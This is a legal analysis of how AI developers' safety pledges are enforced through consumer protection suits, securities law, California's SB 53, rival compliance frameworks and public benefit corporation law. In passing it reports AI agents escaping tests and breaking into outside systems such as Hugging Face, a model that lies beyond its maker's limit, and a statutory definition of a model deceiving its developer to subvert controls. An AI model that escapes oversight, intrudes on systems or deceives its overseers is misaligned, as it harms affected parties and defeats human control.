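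On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By 4 November, the FTC had announced no legal action in the inquiry and no date for the testimony. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could be costly and could require design changes to its models. The inquiry followed incidents in which AI agents got into outside systems, so it may focus more on those incidents than on broken pledges.

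State attorneys general have gone further under their own consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman first, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Arizona also argues that OpenAI let commercial priorities displace its original mission (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

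California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed by Attorney General Rob Bonta on 16 November, comes closest to testing in court what a company has said about the safety of its frontier models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

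If OpenAI did give those assurances, Bonta has an easier task than someone suing over a broken promise, because a company may make a promise sincerely and later change its mind. A company that describes its tests as strictly controlled is making a claim about the present, and its own records can show whether that was true.

### Securities fraud

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements connected with buying or selling shares. An investor must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, that she relied on it when she bought or sold, and that she lost money as a result. If the shares trade on an efficient public market, courts presume that she relied on the price and that the price reflected the statement. This presumption makes it practical for thousands of investors to sue together for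 damages. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

A company that breaks a pledge to wait for safeguard Y did not lie if it intended to wait when it made the pledge and later changed its mind. But in *Wharf (Holdings) v. United International Holdings* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a company commits fraud if it sells an option while secretly intending not to honor it. Investors would therefore look for messages showing that managers never planned to wait for Y, and for later statements falsely claiming that the company was following the pledge.

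Shareholders would still need to show a loss, so they could sue only if the share price fell when the truth about the broken pledge came out. If an unsafe early release brings in customers and the price rises, shareholders have profited from the broken pledge and have no claim, however much danger the release creates for everyone else.

### Puffery, and what changes with "we aim to"

Companies accused of deception or securities fraud often reply that their statements were puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. The Ninth Circuit applied this defense to a corporate code of conduct in *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union Local 338 Retirement Fund v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). Hewlett-Packard had promoted its high ethical standards while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was violating them. He resigned in 2010, the share price fell, and a pension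 fund sued. The court ruled for the company because a code of conduct is "inherently aspirational" and doesn't imply that everyone always follows it.

Courts do not always dismiss statements about safety as puffery. In 2012, a federal judge in Texas let shareholders of the oil company BP proceed with some of their claims that it had overstated its progress on safety reforms before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Investors can check a statement that a company has carried out a particular reform, unlike a general statement that it values safety.

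The hypothetical pledge is specific enough that a court would probably not call it puffery. The company could instead have written, "We aim not to release a model above threshold X without safeguard Y."

| Claim | Who can sue | "We will not" | "We aim not to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | Works only if the pledge is in a contract | At most a duty to try |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on it | Possible for a recruit who lost money | Fails |
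| Charitable trust | An attorney general, some donors | Possible only if donors gave money on these terms | Depends on the terms of the gift |
| Deceptive practices | The FTC | Fairly strong if the company hid the breach | Possible if the company had no such aim |
| Securities fraud | Investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission | Possible if the company lied and the price then fell | Possible if it had no such aim and the price then fell |

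If a company says only that it "aims to" adopt a safeguard, a promissory estoppel claim fails because an aim is not a clear promise. A contract claim is very weak, since a company can miss a target it honestly tried to reach. Deception and fraud claims are still possible, but they are narrower. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for an opinion it doesn't hold, or for one that misleads investors because it omits important facts about its basis. By the same reasoning, "we aim to" would be false if managers had already cancelled work on the safeguard. But proving this would usually take internal documents, which outsiders rarely see before they sue.

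The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are closer to aims than promises, so someone who relied on one of them would have a much weaker case than someone who had relied on the company's old pledge to pause.

### What Anthropic's stock market listing changed

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Private investors could already sue it for lying to them, but the listing gave it far more shareholders and made it liable even for honest mistakes in the prospectus.

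This stricter rule comes from section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. A buyer must show that the company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement or misleading omission that mattered. She doesn't have to prove that Anthropic knew about it or, usually, that she relied on it.

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Suppose a false statement about safety came to light and the price fell to $60. Buyers in the offering who still held their shares could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. Losses above the offering price do not count, so the shares could fall about a quarter from their $111.50 opening price before anyone had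 a claim under this section.

Suing is also harder for people who bought on the exchange, because the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement they are suing over. Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. If that registration statement did not cover the employees' shares, later buyers may be unable to prove that it covered theirs.

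The prospectus also limits what investors can claim to have believed. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 mentions in it of Anthropic's "Company Purpose", which is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. But Anthropic also warns that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". It says it tries to reduce catastrophic risks but gives "no assurance that our efforts will be successful". An investor who sued because Anthropic had failed to benefit humanity would have to explain why she relied on the stated purpose despite these warnings.

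Anthropic also needs protection against investors who think it is too careful. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, and thinks it understates the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A month later, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model without waiting for its rivals. If the share price had fallen, buyers might have complained that nobody had told them to expect this, and Anthropic could have pointed to its warning, quoted by The New Republic (2026), that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

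Courts give weight to warnings that accompany predictions. Congress also gave listed companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements that carry meaningful warnings, but excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic's statements about its plans may therefore have more protection now than they had in the prospectus. But warnings don't excuse a false statement about the present. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had described privacy problems as a risk without disclosing one it had already discovered.

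Investors who believe Anthropic has misled them can sell their shares or sue, but they cannot outvote the founders, who hold 50.1 percent of the votes. Whether shareholders can also sue over the company's public mission depends on benefit corporation law.

Amodei's essay of 30 November, published after the listing, said that Anthropic was delaying pretraining. If the company had secretly begun on schedule, investors who bought on the news and later lost money could point to a definite false statement. The essay also said that the company would stop if it lost faith in safe AI, but to sue over that assurance, investors would need evidence that Amodei did not mean it when he wrote it.

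## When does legislation make a company's own safety policy binding?

Contract, fraud and consumer law apply to a safety pledge only in special circumstances, but a legislature can require AI developers to publish a safety framework and set fines for any developer that doesn't follow its own. The developer still writes most of the framework.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes a company's own safety policy binding. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

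### How California's SB 53 works

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

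A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A cyberattack in which people closely direct the model may therefore fall outside the definition.

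When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

The law doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before the developer has to stop. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models without a particular safeguard. The company whose framework promised that safeguard has broken the law, but the one whose framework promised only measures its managers considered appropriate probably hasn't.

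A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval for the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

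A large developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, to publish or send a required document, or to report a critical safety incident. It also violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. A good-faith statement is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances. The law has no similar exemption for departing from the framework.

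The fine is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the main duties cover, so a company would rarely delay a flagship model just to avoid the fine. But the law doesn't specify how to count violations, and a company that broke the same rule every day for months might owe far more. A company found to have ignored its own safety rules could also lose customers, and the judgment could help others who are suing it.

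SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a release, although it leaves the state's powers under other laws intact. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report violations to the attorney general, and it lets them sue a company that retaliates. Their reports may matter a great deal, because most of the evidence of whether a company followed its framework is inside the company.

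### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| Law | Status and dates | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Among "recent and pending state laws" in June 2026 | Safety duties for frontier developers |
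| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies can use the code to show that they do |

An April 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq gives the date for New York, and WXXI News reported that developers must register with the state from November 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the Illinois measure and discusses an OpenAI proposal to write all three states' rules into federal law.

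Unlike SB 53, the EU AI Act itself requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Companies can choose to sign a code of practice, which calls for a safety framework as one way to show compliance. A company that writes a narrower framework still has the same duties under the Act. The fines are also much larger than California's, at up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

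### Why a company would keep two policies

Every specific promise that a company adds to its SB 53 framework gives the attorney general another rule to enforce, and the law offers no reward for a more demanding framework. Even managers who intend to keep a promise may prefer to put it in another document, since they can't foresee every situation and good faith is no defense if they depart from the text. The obvious solution is to keep an ambitious voluntary policy and write a second, narrower one to comply with the law.

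Even when a company has a second document, SB 53 still covers what it claims about its voluntary policy, because the law bans false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk in general. If a company skipped several of the policy's checks but announced that a model had passed them all, the attorney general could sue. If it admitted skipping them, it would have made no false statement, and SB 53 would not punish the broken promise.

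### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. It also summarizes for the public a separate Safety and Security Framework for the EU code, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the EU framework is stricter.

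The Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework define the worst dangers in nearly the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches that level. For example, a model that can carry out novel cyberattacks on hardened targets without human help is "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework and "Tier 3" in the Frontier Governance Framework. Under the newer framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and a model within that level "may be approved for continued development and internal use". One could infer that OpenAI must stop developing a model whose risk is unacceptable, but a court would probably want a clearer rule before imposing a fine.

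The two documents are closer on outside testing, since neither firmly promises it. SB 53 doesn't require it either. OpenAI has to describe its approach and then disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it could report that none were.

The difference over internal use matters more in practice. The Preparedness Framework covers significant new agents that only OpenAI's staff use. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around the company's oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to catastrophic risk from internal use generally, and gives evading oversight as only one example. The Frontier Governance Framework's scope may therefore be narrower than the statute allows.

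The new document has no equivalent of the clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which covered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. If the same dispute arose today, OpenAI's critics would need to find another rule that the company had broken.

OpenAI's legal text, the Frontier Governance Framework, is in some respects stricter than its Preparedness Framework, although Not For Private Gain calls it "watered-down". It covers much smaller disasters, because its threshold for severe harm is close to the one in SB 53. It also covers harmful manipulation, though it treats that work as exploratory, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. Only the Preparedness Framework has a competitor clause. If OpenAI used that clause to relax its safeguards, it would still have to keep the risk acceptable under the Frontier Governance Framework, though OpenAI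 itself judges what is acceptable.

The boundary between the documents is not entirely clear either. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. California could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework, and OpenAI could answer that it only meant to point readers to more information.

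### Anthropic's two frameworks

When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, it wrote that the RSP would continue to express its view of best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

The compliance framework covers some risks that the RSP does not. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the framework addresses cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as well as weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The RSP has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos Preview. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and that it deals with statutory definitions in separate documents.

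The RSP contains Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model, its duty to publish Risk Reports, and the requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve some of those reports. If SB 53 applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic could break any of these promises without violating the law, as long as it didn't mislead the public about what it had done.

In December 2025 Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly later", once models became more capable or competition intensified. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from the RSP. SB 53 makes it hard for a company to drop a promise secretly, but doesn't stop it from doing so openly. Had the pledge been in the compliance framework, the law would have required Anthropic to publish the new text and justify the change,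 which it did anyway.

### Does the legal text show what a company will stand behind?

Not For Private Gain argues that the narrower Frontier Governance Framework "casts serious doubt" on OpenAI's commitment to anything that framework leaves out. The inference is most persuasive for the rule about halting development. The framework's drafters reused the Preparedness Framework's definitions of the most dangerous models, so they must have known that the halting rule was attached to those definitions.

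The reply is that legal duties should be minimal and certain. A company needs to know in advance what would break the law, and if it could be fined for missing any goal it published, it would publish fewer goals. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it argued for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that could change as the industry learned what worked. Ambitious voluntary policies also give legislators something to copy, and Williams and Freund point out that company frameworks have already served as a foundation for regulation. If companies cut their voluntary policies down to the legal minimum, legislators would have less to draw on when writing the next law.

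This is a good argument for keeping test scores and particular security tools out of a legal document, but a weaker one for leaving out the halt, which is a fairly simple rule. The hard part of applying it is deciding whether a model is Critical, and OpenAI has to make almost the same decision to apply Tier 3 in its legal framework.

OpenAI's slowdown on Astra, however, counts against the critics. OpenAI cited the Preparedness Framework for the slowdown less than three months after leaving the halt out of its legal framework, so it still treated the voluntary document as relevant. The legal framework is better evidence of what OpenAI will let California enforce than of everything OpenAI intends to do.

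By November, OpenAI's practice had gone further in some ways than either document. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and again before release. It also wrote that responsible frontier training should, for now, be done without live internet access. OpenAI could add both rules to the Frontier Governance Framework, where California could enforce them. It could do so soon, because OpenAI has committed there to keeping the framework "state-of-the-art" and to assessing it by 1 January 2027, within 12 months of the law's effective date.

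### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

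The accord asks for more on auditing than SB 53, which only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors. But a company that never hired an auditor would face no penalty under the accord. California might be able to act if the company falsely claimed that an auditor had checked how it manages catastrophic risk, because SB 53 prohibits such false statements regardless of where the company promised the audit.

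### Enforcement so far

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued over OpenAI's assurances to the public. The suit concerns conduct similar to the false statements that SB 53 bans, but he seeks remedies beyond that law's fines. The outcome could still affect how companies describe their safeguards.

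Outsiders will find it hard to follow enforcement that doesn't reach court. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish annual reports on what they receive, but only in anonymized and aggregated form.

Companies may not have to report some serious incidents to the state. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Three of the law's four definitions require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior. OpenAI's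 agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably had to report the incident only if the agents had deceived it in this way.

### What Congress might change

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, so Congress could replace it with a stronger or weaker law. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, justified state action partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

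In the first week of June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. The same week, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed a national framework based on the state laws and a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The White House also issued an executive order on advanced AI that week, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

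Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also override some state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as language for discussion. He favored common federal standards for incident reporting and public disclosure of testing, both of which SB 53 now covers in California. The draft would leave states in charge of child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability. After criticism, Anthropic planned to clarify that states could also set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

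In its Advanced AI Framework, on which it based the draft, Anthropic had said that Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Cimino acknowledged that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law, and explained that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI bill that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the draft was nowhere near the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had said preemption would require.

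One part of the draft would go further than SB 53 by letting the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. The court would consider the danger of the model itself, so a company could not protect itself by promising less in its framework. Mowshowitz objected that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, especially since the company would probably choose the evaluator. Cimino replied to critics of the burden of proof that such a substantial power needs protection against abuse, but he agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

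If Congress took over the regulation of safety frameworks from the states without requiring companies to follow their frameworks, OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance documents would become voluntary pledges too.

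## What does public benefit corporation status require?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors have duties under corporate law that would still apply however Congress changed the rules on safety frameworks. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has allowed PBCs since 2013. Shareholders can enforce the directors' duty in court, but it is weaker than the name "public benefit corporation" suggests.

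### How the Delaware statute works

A company becomes a public benefit corporation (PBC) by naming at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, almost anything good for someone other than the shareholders can qualify, including artistic, religious and technological benefits. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's stated benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. This statement includes no test, threshold or safeguard.

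The directors must run the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. The statute doesn't rank these interests or assign them weights.

The statute also protects directors who get the balance wrong. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision can therefore pass even if most sensible people would have voted against it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested, so someone with a billion dollars in shares could vote to release a profitable model and still count as disinterested. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance has not acted disloyally or in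 bad faith for the purposes of personal liability. Since most Delaware charters already excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, such a director would probably owe no damages.

At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, and assesses the results. If the board measured progress by the number of safety papers published, it could truthfully report a good year even if the company had weakened its safeguards. The charter can require the company to publish the statement or use an outside standard, but the statute does not.

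### What ordinary directors owe

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess their everyday decisions, so they too can delay a dangerous product if they believe that lawsuits and lost trust would cost more in the end. They have much less freedom when they admit that a sacrifice will never pay off. In 2010, a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defense that Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, had adopted to preserve the site's culture of public service. The two men together controlled the company, but the judge ruled that they had chosen a for-profit form and could not use it to defeat the interests of another shareholder, eBay.

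A public benefit corporation (PBC) differs most from an ordinary corporation when control of the company is being sold. Under the doctrine from *Revlon*, a 1986 case, an ordinary board must then seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story reprinted by La Nación, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have violated their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a PBC could have weighed their doubts about him against the price.

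PBC status gives directors more reasons they may lawfully act on, but it doesn't change who can hold them accountable. As in other corporations, shareholders normally elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them for breach of their duties. Anthropic made this point when it explained its governance in 2023, writing that the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law all push directors to put shareholders' finances first.

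### Who can sue

Shareholders who sue over a failure to balance must together own at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

| Company | 2 percent of its shares | Holding needed to sue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unlisted, worth $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
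| Listed, worth $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million |
| Listed, worth $60 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

In a listed company worth $1.5 trillion, shareholders need $2 million in stock to bring a suit. That is one 750,000th of the total, and a hundred people with $20,000 each could reach it together. Anthropic's listing therefore greatly lowered the shareholding needed for a suit. According to The Tech Portal, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83. At that price, a suit needed shareholders with about $22 billion in stock before trading began. Once the shares were listed, 24,097 shares, worth about $2 million, were enough.

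An advocacy group could afford that many shares, but it would have to buy them before the decision it wanted to challenge. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Delaware law requires the shareholder to have owned shares at the time of the conduct in question.

Members of the public can't sue under the statute, however much a decision harms them. Directors have to consider the interests of people the company affects, but under the statute they owe those people no duty. If a model helped someone carry out a terrorist attack, the victims might sue the company for negligence, but they could not sue its directors for failing to balance their interests against those of shareholders.

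### The first court ruling

A shareholder who meets the ownership requirement must still show that the directors failed in their duty. The first Delaware ruling on what that requires came on 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of money early in 2025. Two investment funds, which already held about a quarter of its common stock and $108.9 million of its debt, offered financing that would let them convert debt into shares at a price far below that of the previous funding round. If they converted everything, they would own about 85 percent of the company. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without a shareholder vote. Other shareholders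 sued, complaining that the committee's financial advisor had made no serious effort to find a better offer.

Cook dismissed the case. He held that a PBC's directors have no duty to get the highest price, because a duty to shareholders alone would be inconsistent with balancing three interests. He left open whether courts should review a PBC board's decision to sell control more strictly, since these shareholders would have lost either way. They had conceded that the committee was disinterested. To show that it was uninformed, they had to allege that it had unreasonably failed to inform itself about all three interests, and they had complained only about money. Their complaint used the phrase "public benefit" once, to describe what kind of company MPower was.

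Cook read the last part of the test, the phrase about "ordinary, sound judgment," to mean corporate waste, a deal so one-sided that no reasonable person would make it. Shareholders almost never prove waste.

Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, wrote that under the ruling PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. The permission has much more force than the duty, because Cook stopped shareholders from punishing a board for accepting too low a price but did not have to decide whether this board had done anything for students. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect informed and disinterested boards with a rational purpose to have "significant protection and flexibility". Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust, so she has an interest in the PBC form's success, but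 the decision supports her reading.

### Two boards, one duty

Suppose an AI company that is a PBC has pledged not to release a model without a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The filter isn't ready, and waiting for it would delay the release by three months and cost the company $6 billion in revenue.

Suppose one board drops the filter and releases the model. Before voting, the directors hear from the safety staff, compare the model with what rivals already sell, and conclude that the revenue will pay for research that makes later models safer. A shareholder with $2 million in stock sues. She can prove that the company broke its pledge, but she loses because the court asks whether the directors balanced the three interests. The minutes show that they discussed all three, no director had a conflict of interest, and a sensible person could have voted the same way.

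Her case would be stronger if the minutes showed that nobody had asked about the danger, but she might still lose. Morrison Foerster notes that Cook's reasoning could let directors defend themselves by showing that they had considered any one of the three interests. If later courts agree, a board that studied only the revenue would have informed itself well enough. The firm advises boards not to rely on this, because the MPower shareholders had ignored the balancing duty altogether.

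Another board with the same facts waits for the filter and gives up the $6 billion, without claiming that the delay will ever pay for itself. A shareholder who sues over the lost revenue faces the same obstacles and also loses. PBC status helps this board, because an ordinary board would have been wise to argue that the delay served the company's long-term value. But many ordinary boards could honestly argue this about a model that might help kill people, so PBC status makes less difference in practice than in law.

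The law would therefore accept both decisions. If the company had put the promise about the filter in its safety framework under California's SB 53, the board that released the model would face more legal risk, unless the company had changed the framework first. Directors of any Delaware corporation breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly make it break the law, even for profit. They must also make a good-faith effort to monitor its most serious risks. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker that was not a public benefit corporation, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people.

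PBC status may lead a company to keep better records. Shareholders can often inspect board minutes before they sue. Akerman, a law firm that advises boards to document how they balance competing interests, notes that Cook repeatedly emphasized the plaintiffs' failure to get such records. A board that expects shareholders to read its minutes has a reason to discuss safety properly, or at least to make the minutes show that it did.

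### Giving up the status, and what xAI did

The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required approval from holders of two thirds of a company's outstanding voting shares for it to become or stop being a PBC. The legislature removed that rule in 2020, so the change now follows the general rule for charter amendments, under which the board proposes a change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it. Unless Anthropic's charter sets a higher threshold, its founders could approve the change with their 50.1 percent of the votes, but the board would have to propose it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board's members.

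xAI has already given up its status, under Nevada law. Musk incorporated the company there in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, whose purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", as The Decoder reported. Nevada also required a yearly public report on that impact. State records show that xAI ended the status on 9 May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays reporting by CNBC. Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was then still before a California court.

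xAI made no announcement, and a year later Fortune (2025) still listed it among the AI companies that were public benefit corporations. A listed company could hardly leave so quietly, because it would have to put the change to a shareholder vote.

It is unclear what giving up its public benefit status allowed xAI to do that it couldn't do before. xAI later released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, but the board of a Delaware public benefit corporation could have approved the same release.

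### What studies have found

There is little other evidence on how benefit corporations, especially large ones, behave under pressure. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, both far smaller than Anthropic.

J. Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations it examined had published the report their states required. Most were small companies under statutes stricter than Delaware's, so the result is a poor guide to what a closely watched company like Anthropic will do. But it suggests that a duty to report achieves little if nobody checks whether companies comply.

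*The Future or Fancy?* (2021), by Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, found that conventional, profit-seeking venture capital firms were investing in Delaware PBCs. This is encouraging for founders who want the form and need money, but it also suggests that those investors did not expect the public benefit to cost them much. Neither study tested whether the status changes a company's decisions. That would require comparing PBCs with similar ordinary companies, which is difficult because founders who already care about a mission are more likely to choose the form.

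### Is permission enough?

Defenders of public benefit corporations argue that legal permission to sacrifice profit matters most when investors are pressing for higher profits. A board that wants to delay a model can say so without inventing a financial reason, and it can refuse a high bid from a reckless buyer. Lawyers call this protection a "sweet pill", after the "poison pill" that ordinary companies use against takeovers. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even if doing so reduces near-term shareholder value.

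This argument is sound, but it applies less to Anthropic than to a PBC with ordinary shares and many small shareholders, because the founders' votes and the trust's power over the board already make a hostile takeover of Anthropic very difficult.

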